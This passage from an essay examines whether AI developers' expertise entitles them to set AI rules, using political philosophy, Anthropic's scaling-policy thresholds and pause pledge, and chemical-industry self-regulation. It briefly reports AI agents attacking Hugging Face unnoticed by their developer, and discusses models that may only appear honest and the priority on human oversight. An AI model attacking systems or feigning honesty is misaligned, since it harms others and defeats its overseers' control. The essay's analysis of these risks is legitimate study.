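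AI executives make a complaint similar to Caplan's when they say that legislators don't understand the technology. The economists on his panel can only strike rules down, which leaves consumers to buy what they like. Developers who write safety rules help determine which dangers other people live with, so they can't say they are merely stopping the majority from interfering.

Caplan also suspected that the acceptability test was democracy in disguise. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, published in Cato Unbound, he argued that if popularity doesn't decide which views are reasonable, he can call most Americans' views on economics unreasonable, and their objections to rule by economists wouldn't count. If popularity does decide, the argument assumes its own conclusion.

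In Cato Unbound's *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy* (2006), Estlund replied that his test is hypothetical. It depends on whether reasonable people *could* accept a claim, however many of them do, whereas democracy requires that people actually authorise their laws. He added that if the superior wisdom of economists were acceptable to every reasonable point of view, the test would favour them over democracy, and they would be entitled to rule, within limits.

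That resolves the circularity, but not the other half of Caplan's complaint, which was about where reasonable disagreement ends. An AI executive could argue that people who doubt his engineers are like people who doubt that vaccines work, and on a narrow technical matter he might be right. The claim that developers know best how they trained a model could well pass Estlund's test. But the claim that they know best how much danger everyone should accept almost certainly could not, because reasonable people disagree about acceptable risk even when they agree on the facts.

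The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes approvingly in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees that expertise is not enough to give anyone power. A nutritionist may not force a diet on people, even if she can prove that it would do them good. But he thinks that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies denying them authority over others, and he uses this to argue that badly informed citizens should lose the vote. He therefore avoids the fallacy of inferring that people should rule because they know best.

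Developers could use Brennan's principle to argue against ignorant legislators, but not to claim the legislators' power, because disqualifying one group does not settle who should decide instead. A legislature that lacks knowledge can appoint officials who have it. The principle also applies to companies. OpenAI did not realise for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is at least some evidence that it was incompetent at controlling them.

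### Better choices from a worse menu

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that Estlund's argument does not rule out every kind of epistocracy, and offers a simpler reason why greater expertise needn't bring greater authority. Decision-makers may have different options. A mediocre choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a poor one, so it may be better to put the less expert group in charge.

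This applies fairly directly to AI companies. A developer can change its own model, but it can't compel its rivals to do the same, prosecute a criminal who misuses a model or stockpile vaccines, as a government can. Officials who understand the models less well and choose less cleverly might therefore still protect people better than a brilliant company could by adjusting its own product. The argument has no force where the government refuses to act, because the company's modest options are then the only ones in use.

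Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, makes the most damaging criticism of Estlund. He says that a sound objection to epistocracy can't rule out every plausible form of government, and that Estlund's would. He supports this by arguing that the worry about hidden bias applies to voters too.

The best argument that voters decide well is a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, then the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. In Mulligan's example, a majority vote of more than 2,633 people who are each right 52% of the time is more reliable than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But a reasonable person could think that real voters' biases cancel this advantage, so if a reasonable suspicion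 of bias disqualifies the educated, it also disqualifies the electorate. Mulligan cites Caplan's findings that voters underrate markets and foreign trade, and studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008.

Estlund replies that democracy is the default. Under majority rule nobody is formally and permanently subject to another group of citizens, so epistocracy carries an extra burden of proof. Mulligan answers that officials in government agencies already make binding rules with little control from voters, and that if no one can justify ruling, the natural default is no government at all. His point about the default is harder to answer than his point about agencies, which seems weaker because a legislature can rewrite an agency's powers or abolish it.

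Mulligan is also persuasive about evidence. Estlund would let a citizen reject epistocracy because of a trait that she can't name and nobody could test for. Mulligan replies that a reasonable objection needs some evidence, though not conclusive evidence. The objection to AI developers meets this stricter standard because their commercial interest in releasing models is well documented. The same objection doesn't defeat democracy, because although legislators may take donations from AI companies, they don't live on the companies' sales, and voters can remove them. So Mulligan's criticism may help defend rule by some experts, but it does little to defend rule by AI developers.

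### Raz's service conception

Estlund's approach still relies on a disputed distinction between reasonable and unreasonable people. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's rival theory does not need this distinction, and it gives experts a much stronger claim to authority. In his *service conception*, authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it.

Raz is describing practical authority. When a legitimate authority gives someone an order, she has a reason to do as she is told and a reason to stop acting on her own view of the matter. Suppose an experienced guide tells a climber to turn back. If he has authority over her on the mountain, she should turn back because he told her to, rather than treat his opinion as one more consideration in making her own decision.

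As Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains, Raz sets three clear conditions for this to be justified:

1. The person does better at acting on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority than by relying on her own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. Getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself. The guide may choose the route, but he may not choose her husband, even if he would choose well. This is the independence condition.
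3. The authority bases its orders on an honest attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her. A guide who turns back because he wants to watch football fails this one, which Raz calls the dependence thesis.

Elections are not on the list. Under Raz's theory, a private company could in principle have legitimate authority while an elected government lacked it, which makes the theory promising for developers. Authority can also vary from person to person. The guide's order binds a novice but perhaps not another guide who knows the mountain better.

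There may be a fourth condition. When Raz restated his theory in 2006, he wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. Otherwise they can't use that authority to act better. Kirby argues that Raz was inconsistent, because his defence of governments that promote a true view of the good life, even among citizens who reject it, only works without this condition. The condition matters for AI because most people can't check whether a developer's judgement is better than their own. If authority must be knowable, a developer would have to show them that it is.

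Consent plays a small part in the theory. According to Kirby, Raz thinks consent usually can't justify an authority that fails the theory's conditions, although it may be decisive in marginal cases. Some critics object that Raz leaves out the special bond that ought to connect a government to the people it governs. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply that bond.

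### Advice and orders

Stephen Darwall thinks that the theory confuses good advice with authority. Fabienne Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, retells his example of a financial expert who knows how her client should save for retirement. The client would do best to treat everything she says as an order, but she has no right to order him to save, and he wrongs nobody if he spends the money instead. Darwall argues that practical authority requires the standing to hold someone to account. The expert's knowledge of pensions doesn't give her that standing, but an elected government can have it because it comes from a process through which citizens answer to one another.

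Raz agreed that expertise is not enough when the only thing in favour of an instruction is that an expert thinks it correct. But he maintained that expertise still matters when combined with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate.

Peter partly sides with Raz. Darwall assumes that people can be accountable only to one another, not to experts. She replies that people hold themselves accountable for what they believe as well as for what they do, and that someone who ignores plain evidence deserves blame for it. If the evidence shows what he ought to do, he can also deserve blame for failing to do it. But she accepts that an order, unlike advice, must change the situation so that a reason the person already had now applies. For instance, drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but that reason doesn't determine which side until somebody picks one. Once an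 authority picks the left, they have a duty to drive there.

She also insists that a legitimate authority must know what it is doing, or be ready to defer to people who do. If a panicking flight attendant shouts random instructions that happen to empty the plane quickly, the passengers are lucky, but he has no legitimate authority over them. This is a problem for companies that rely on output legitimacy, because a developer can't establish its authority by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet.

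The main limit Peter sees is that expertise "tends to run out rather quickly" in politics. Questions such as abortion and climate policy mix uncertain facts with disputed values, and other people can validly contest what the experts say. An appeal to expertise then no longer justifies anything, and authority has to come from procedures that people can hold one another to. For example, two neighbours who can't work out who is right about a fence can still appoint an arbitrator and accept the decision.

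Peter's argument weakens Dean Ball's case for trusting developers while the science is immature. Ball may be right that developers will learn fastest. But on Peter's account, if nobody has robust knowledge, developers have no expert authority to claim, though being the least ignorant party gives them a good claim to be heard. Peter holds that governments also lose legitimacy when they disregard available expertise, so legislators can't simply ignore what developers have learned.

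### Can people tell who the experts are?

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) starts from the idea that an expert's authority compensates for other people's poor judgement. A person who follows the expert avoids mistakes he would have made by himself. But this works only if he is much better at picking out the expert than at answering the original question, because the expert will make some mistakes too. If he is equally bad at both, following the person he picks won't make him more likely to be right.

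Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and so can tell a good shoemaker from a bad one. Many skills can be judged this way by people who lack them, but moral judgement can't. People can decide whether someone else has judged a moral question well only by using their own moral judgement, which is the ability they were supposed to need help with.

Political rule adds a further difficulty, because a ruler needs authority over most of the population. Citizens with different values will identify different people as wise, and each might be justified in following a different expert, so no expert would have authority over the whole community. Viehoff calls the two requirements the identifiability and convergence conditions, and he argues against epistocracy because pluralistic societies are very unlikely to meet both. His argument doesn't rely on a premise about human equality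 or on dividing people into reasonable and unreasonable.

He considers whether people could converge on some outward sign instead, as a child obeys its parents without asking whether they know best. Society might, for example, follow whoever holds a certain title. He thinks such an arrangement would decay. Authority brings money and admiration, so people would acquire the title without the expertise, and those who obeyed would have no way to notice. The equivalent in AI would be to trust whichever company had the best reputation for safety. A company can build that reputation through care or through good publicity, and the public would struggle to tell which.

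Viehoff's argument is about moral expertise, and he admits that scientific experts are easier to identify than moral ones. In his example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't reach the patient tells someone else what to do. That person ought to obey. The doctor only needs to know about hearts, because the helper already has a duty to save the patient. Similarly, Viehoff says that if citizens have democratically imposed a duty on themselves to limit the spread of a disease, and obeying the chief scientist is the best way to fulfill it, the chief scientist may have authority over how they do it.

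Developers could claim authority of this limited kind. If an AI agent were attacking a hospital's computers, the hospital's staff would probably have a duty to do what the developer's engineers told them. But the duty would depend on an aim the staff already had, and it would end with the emergency. It would give the engineers no say over whether the hospital should use AI.

Finally, Viehoff separates two claims that discussions of epistocracy often confuse. The first is that people must obey someone because she is an expert, and the second is that experts should fill positions whose authority comes from somewhere else. He rejects the first for politics, and denies that experts have a *right* to any office, since an expert who deserves recognition could be given a prize instead. But voters have some reason to choose reliable people, and citizens can benefit from a competent official even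 if they can't tell that she is competent. A government could therefore appoint a former OpenAI engineer to regulate AI, and her orders would bind companies because of her office.

### A rule about biology questions

An invented but realistic rule shows what these theories imply for AI. A frontier developer decides that its model will explain how viruses spread and how vaccines work, but will not provide laboratory methods that could make a virus more dangerous. The developer's staff biologists set this limit after testing what the model could teach people. Its terms of use forbid customers from tricking the model into answering anyway.

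The first case is a student who uses the model. The company exercises authority over her through its terms, which tell her not to get around the model's refusal. The refusal itself only withholds something, so it isn't an exercise of authority. She has good reason not to help anyone make a dangerous virus, for instance by posting a method online without realising what it is. The company's biologists can tell which details matter and she can't, so she does better by following the rule. Deciding for herself which of these methods to read also has little value. The rule therefore meets Raz's three conditions, as long as the company drew the line because of the danger and not to avoid embarrassing headlines. It is less certain that she can know the rule meets them, because she hasn't seen the tests.

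The rule fails the normal justification thesis, however, for a virologist who is developing a vaccine. She knows more than the company's staff about which methods are dangerous in her laboratory, and her university has approved the work. Following the rule makes her worse at acting on her own reasons, which include protecting people from disease. Unlike her, the company knows how many people with bad intentions claim to be virologists. That may justify refusing her, but it doesn't make the company a better judge of her work. The staff of Hugging Face had a similar problem with AI companies' filters when they were investigating an attack.

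A badly drawn version of the rule could fail the independence condition as well. Suppose the model also refused to discuss a patient's inherited disease with her, in case someone else could use the genetic information. She has strong reason to make decisions about her own body herself, even if the company would make them better.

Like the other users, the virologist accepted the terms when she opened her account, so she has a duty to keep to them whether or not the company knows best. This duty comes from her agreement, so it doesn't conflict with Raz's view that consent seldom creates authority. The duty is weaker if she had no realistic alternative, or if the company rewrote the terms after she came to depend on the model. But consent justifies most usage rules better than expertise does, and it covers the users for whom the argument from expertise fails.

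The developer may also want its rule to bind a rival, perhaps by having it written into an industry standard. But the rival employs biologists too, and it knows its own model better than anyone else does. If expertise about a model qualifies a company to make rules for it, then the rival should make its own. The argument from expertise therefore counts against one developer making rules for another, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to defend industry-wide standards.

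The rival has a reason to coordinate, because if one model withholds a dangerous method and another supplies it, the refusal protects nobody. Peter's account suggests that an order which triggered this reason could be legitimate, like the order to drive on the left. A driver gains nothing by being the only one on the right, but a company might gain customers by answering questions its competitors refuse. The rival therefore needs assurance that the others will comply, and a competitor's announcement provides little. The rival also has grounds to suspect that the competitor drew the line to suit its own product, which would violate the dependence thesis. A public regulator could provide the assurance with less reason for suspicion. So could a standards body that the rival had agreed to join, but a company that stayed out would not have agreed to the body's rules.

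The hardest case is a bystander, such as a bus driver who has never used the model but would be among those who fall ill if somebody used it to cause an epidemic. The rule doesn't tell her to do anything, so it is hard even to apply Raz's theory, which compares following an authority with deciding for oneself. But the rule helps determine how much danger she lives with, and it may well make her safer. She can benefit from the company's decision without having a duty to accept that the company had the right to make it.

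The company could make a claim that does apply to her, namely that she and the legislators she votes for ought to leave dangerous biology to the developers. For most people, this is what step 4 amounts to. She would certainly do better to trust the company's biologists than her own guesses about viruses. However, Viehoff notes that anyone who can identify a more reliable judge just as easily has reason to follow that judge instead, and a public health agency with access to classified intelligence might be one. She also can't count on the company to weigh her reasons properly, because it hears constantly from customers who want fewer refusals and hardly ever from her. If she has an illness that the virologist's work might cure, an over-strict rule could harm her too, and the company has no special insight into how she would balance the two dangers.

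Consent doesn't justify the rule for the bus driver as it did for users, because she gave none and nobody can give it for her. A patient may accept a risky treatment for himself, but not for the rest of the ward. Estlund recognises one substitute for actual consent. He argues that if it would be morally wrong for someone to refuse to consent to an authority, that authority can bind her as if she had consented. He thinks this is true of a decent jury system, because its tendency to reach the right verdict is evident from every qualified point of view. The bus driver has no comparable assurance about a company that writes the rule, tests its own compliance and profits from the product, so she does nothing wrong by refusing.

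The developer should still keep its rule, at least until there is a law. Answering every question would also be a decision about the bus driver's safety, and a much worse one. A pharmacist has to lock up poisons even if nobody elected him, but that duty doesn't entitle him to decide how the town regulates them. Likewise, the developer would have no grounds for complaint if the bus driver asked her legislature for a stricter or looser rule.

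## Which parts of an AI rule can technical expertise decide?

Step 2 of the argument from expertise is that good rules for an AI system depend on the builders' knowledge of its risks. That is true of at least part of any such rule. The size of that part is easiest to see in a safety framework, where many rules take the form "if a model can do some dangerous thing, the company will not release it without a certain safeguard."

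Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections, including filters on dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anyone who writes such a rule has to make at least six decisions.

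| Decision | What it means for the weapons rule | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Why these weapons are on the list and fraud, for example, is not | Mainly a value judgement |
| How to measure capability | Whether the model really helps a beginner | Mainly empirical |
| How much evidence is enough | Whether to act on suspicion or wait for proof | Mixed |
| What remaining risk is acceptable | How often the filters may fail | Mainly a value judgement |
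| Who bears the risk | Whether strangers may be exposed for customers' benefit | Mainly a value judgement |
| What delay is worth | What the company would gain and lose by waiting | Mixed |

### Harms, risks and the people exposed

A toxicologist can estimate how many people a weapon might kill, but her training doesn't tell her whether a framework should deal only with mass death. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. It handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 version removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect those risks to be catastrophic, which would be a partly empirical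 reason. The policy also has no category for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes them among the four risks for which he wants mandatory testing. Anthropic's knowledge of hacking is the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from a judgement about what each set of rules is for.

Anthropic mostly describes the remaining risk in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post about the company's report, reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its risk rating for the more basic chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had failed to notice. Finding the gap was technical work, and it rightly changed the estimate. But technical work cannot show that a "low" risk is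 acceptable. Under Anthropic's policy, each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the decision rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Anthropic also writes that it aims to make its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". That total doesn't show who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. A positive total can include both a customer who saves an hour a day and a stranger who catches an engineered disease.

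### Measuring a threshold

Developers' skill matters most in measuring what a model can do, though even there it may not produce an answer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its explanation of the February 2026 rewrite that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and it added the safeguards anyway. To do so, it had to judge that adding an unnecessary filter was a smaller mistake than leaving out a necessary one, which the test results could not settle.

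Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, shows how many choices go into a measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because its models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy.

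Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress, so that two normal years of progress happen in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the rate would give 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than hiring or extra computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

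People with access to much the same evidence disagreed about whether this had happened. In August, Anthropic said that the signs suggested a speed-up of less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

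A second METR study, published the same day, looked at progress up to October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the study's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' findings and thought the threshold had been crossed. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

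Two is well inside METR's interval, so more careful arithmetic would not have settled the matter. The answer depended on whether a doubling had to be proven or only plausible, and on whether a forecast could count. The number itself is also a choice. Anthropic wants to catch the point at which AI starts to improve itself dramatically, but it says this "has proven difficult to operationalize" and accepts that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might also make sense.

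### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in later versions weakened this commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

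The new policy has no such general pledge. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then hold back development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

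Anthropic's most important reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, which had kept governments from acting as it had hoped. It added that it is difficult to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and difficult for one company to build the strongest safeguards alone. On the second point it cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

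Only the last two reasons are technical, and they don't lead to the conclusion by themselves. Under the old pledge, a company that could not build the required safeguard was supposed to stop. To continue anyway, Anthropic has to believe that the world is safer with it at the frontier. That belief depends partly on a forecast of how rivals and governments will behave, which engineers are not specially qualified to make. It also depends on a judgement about which company ought to be in front, and Anthropic can hardly be neutral about that.

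The decision may still have been right. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but became more positive, because they think Anthropic is better off being honest about its constraints than keeping a pledge it would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. But Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

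*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general case for letting companies revise such policies. It argues that readers should judge each change on its merits and not assume that change itself is bad. This is sensible advice about technical details, but it is harder to accept for a pledge, which is meant to bind a company even after its view of the merits has changed. On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company in this way.

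In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Only the claim about safety is mainly technical. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

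Amodei does want to slow down, however, and the choice of how much shows what engineers can contribute to a decision about delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, although Amodei's essay on the plan recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Engineers can report what those six weeks achieved and estimate what six more would achieve. But they should not be the only ones to decide whether a further delay is worth losing ground to competitors or curing someone's illness later.

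### The values a model should hold

The same division applies to OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution. Engineers' knowledge is needed to find out whether training will produce the behaviour these documents describe. A philosopher with an excellent theory of honesty could not tell whether a training run had made a model honest or only good at seeming honest. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of its AI development and have AI search them for training data or methods that conflict with the constitution. It also plans to test Claude's tendencies by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by examining the model's internal workings.

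Technical expertise gives engineers no special advantage in deciding which behaviour is right. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks businesses' instructions above those of ordinary users. Suppose a phone company builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model and instructs it not to mention a refund that customers are owed. OpenAI's engineers can measure how often the model obeys the company and how often it tells the customer, but those measurements don't show which it should do. A consumer lawyer or the customer would have more to contribute to that question.

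Technical facts sometimes bear on questions of values. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above acting on its own ethical judgement. One main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values and be convinced they were good. Someone who knew nothing about training might miss this argument. But the argument doesn't settle who should do the overseeing. A person could accept everything Anthropic's engineers say about flawed training and still conclude that a public body should have final authority over Claude.

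Some AI rules depend on facts that nobody can currently establish. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models, which the company planned to introduce on 12 November 2026. Anthropic will enforce the ban mainly through Claude's ability to end a conversation, so it is partly a rule about the model's own behaviour. In August 2025 Anthropic had said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status. No known experiment would answer that question, so the ban is a moral precaution. It may be a wise one, but Anthropic's engineering expertise can't establish that.

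### When measuring is also deciding

Defenders of the developers can object that these questions can't be separated in practice. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements by accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How sure they need to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so they should demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Similarly, whoever decides what counts as "significantly" helping a beginner, and when to stop testing, partly decides what the weapons rule permits. A legislature might write the rule and still leave the people who run the tests to decide much of what it permits.

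In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi expects developers to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. In November Anthropic did something closer to the opposite when it declared a threshold met based on a forecast. In both cases, the developer decides how its threshold applies to its own model.

The objection is correct about the difficulty, but it doesn't favour the developers. If measurement involves value judgements, the people who will live with the results have a reason to help make those judgements, and they can do so without learning biology. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a juror can apply that standard to DNA evidence without knowing how to sequence DNA. A legislature could likewise decide how strong the evidence of safety must be and who has to provide it. Anthropic made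 this kind of decision in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. Others could then do the measuring, such as the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

The second part of the objection is that outsiders without technical knowledge may set goals that nobody can meet. Eric Schmidt made this complaint about the European requirement that some AI systems explain themselves. The danger is real, because legislators who had never talked to engineers might not know that models can become too capable for a test to be useful, or that the next model can arrive before a laboratory trial ends. But Anthropic's own experts wrote its first policies, which set goals that the company later thought might be impossible to meet alone. They had left the requirements for the most advanced models largely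 undefined, hoping to fill them in later. Their technical knowledge did not prevent this mistake, because they needed to know how AI and politics would develop over several years.

A goal can also be reasonable when nobody can meet it yet. A city may refuse to open a bridge until it can carry a loaded lorry, and if the engineers say that it can't, the bridge should stay closed. The city needs the engineers' advice to know that its rule has this consequence. It could then relax the rule, but the engineers would have no special claim to make that decision.

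### Which experts?

People who understand AI disagree about its dangers. This is a further problem for the argument from expertise, which assumes they broadly agree, at least enough for a developer to speak for them. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The survey is now old, but it shows that experts differed widely over the size of the risk.

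Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on this question. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like power and resources. The sample is small, but the second figure suggests that skill in building AI and knowledge of the arguments about its dangers are partly separate kinds of expertise, so a skilled developer may know much less about those arguments.

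Safety specialists get important things wrong too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR deserves credit for publishing the result. A legislature that consulted leading experts in early 2026 could therefore have received sincere, well-informed advice that was out of date by November.

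When experts disagree, a developer that appeals to "the experts" is usually appealing to its own. These are a skewed sample, because researchers who think the technology is too dangerous to build are less likely to take a job building it. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and doubts that careful operation is enough. Engineers may eventually show which of them is right. Until then, it seems that expertise runs out here, as Fabienne Peter puts it, and authority has to come from a procedure that both sides can accept.

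Experts who agreed on the size of the risk could still disagree about what to do. According to Protos, Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% in September 2025, and he still runs a company that builds the technology. Another researcher could put the chance at only 5% and still think that is far too much danger to impose on people who never agreed to it.

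## What happened when other industries were trusted to regulate themselves because they knew most?

The argument from expertise assumes that the people who understand a danger best will use their knowledge to protect others, even when doing so is against their own interests. Frontier AI is too new to provide much evidence for or against this assumption, but companies in several older industries have had years of discretion over safety, partly because they understood the work better than officials did. American chemical manufacturers wrote their own environmental code. Nuclear plant operators inspected one another's reactors. Large banks calculated how risky their own loans were, and Boeing employees approved parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf.

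Each of these industries also had a public regulator, so none of them shows what companies do without one. The industries differed in what companies could decide for themselves and in who could check those decisions.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

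King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme that left the most important decisions to each company. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of pollution. One code called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they should be. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. The trade association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them", which makes sense if each company is the best judge of its own plants.

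Companies also assessed their own progress. Each year they sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, and no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes.

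There was still a serious argument that self-regulation could work. Members met at thousands of events a year, where strong firms could teach weak ones or embarrass them. New habits might spread, and some ways of cutting pollution also save money. King and Lenox tested whether these softer pressures were enough.

The researchers used figures on toxic emissions from individual plants, which the US Environmental Protection Agency had collected since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, over ten years. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

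Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. While in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members began to clean up faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse at reducing pollution is weak. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms and plants, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The finding that the programme didn't make members better is more secure. Total emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in this period, but Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the main causes were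 public pressure and more efficient production.

King and Lenox suggest two reasons for the failure. First, membership made bad companies harder for outsiders to identify, because they had signed the same code as good ones. Second, the companies shared a reputation. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, whereas a chemical company that pollutes a river suffers mainly if people find out and think badly of it. An association meant to protect a reputation can do so by changing what people believe about the industry, which may be cheaper than changing what the companies do.

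Research on accidents is much more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method, which compares members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. The same two researchers were much less favourable about the programme's effect on pollution, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list that work with King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary schemes can be counter-productive.

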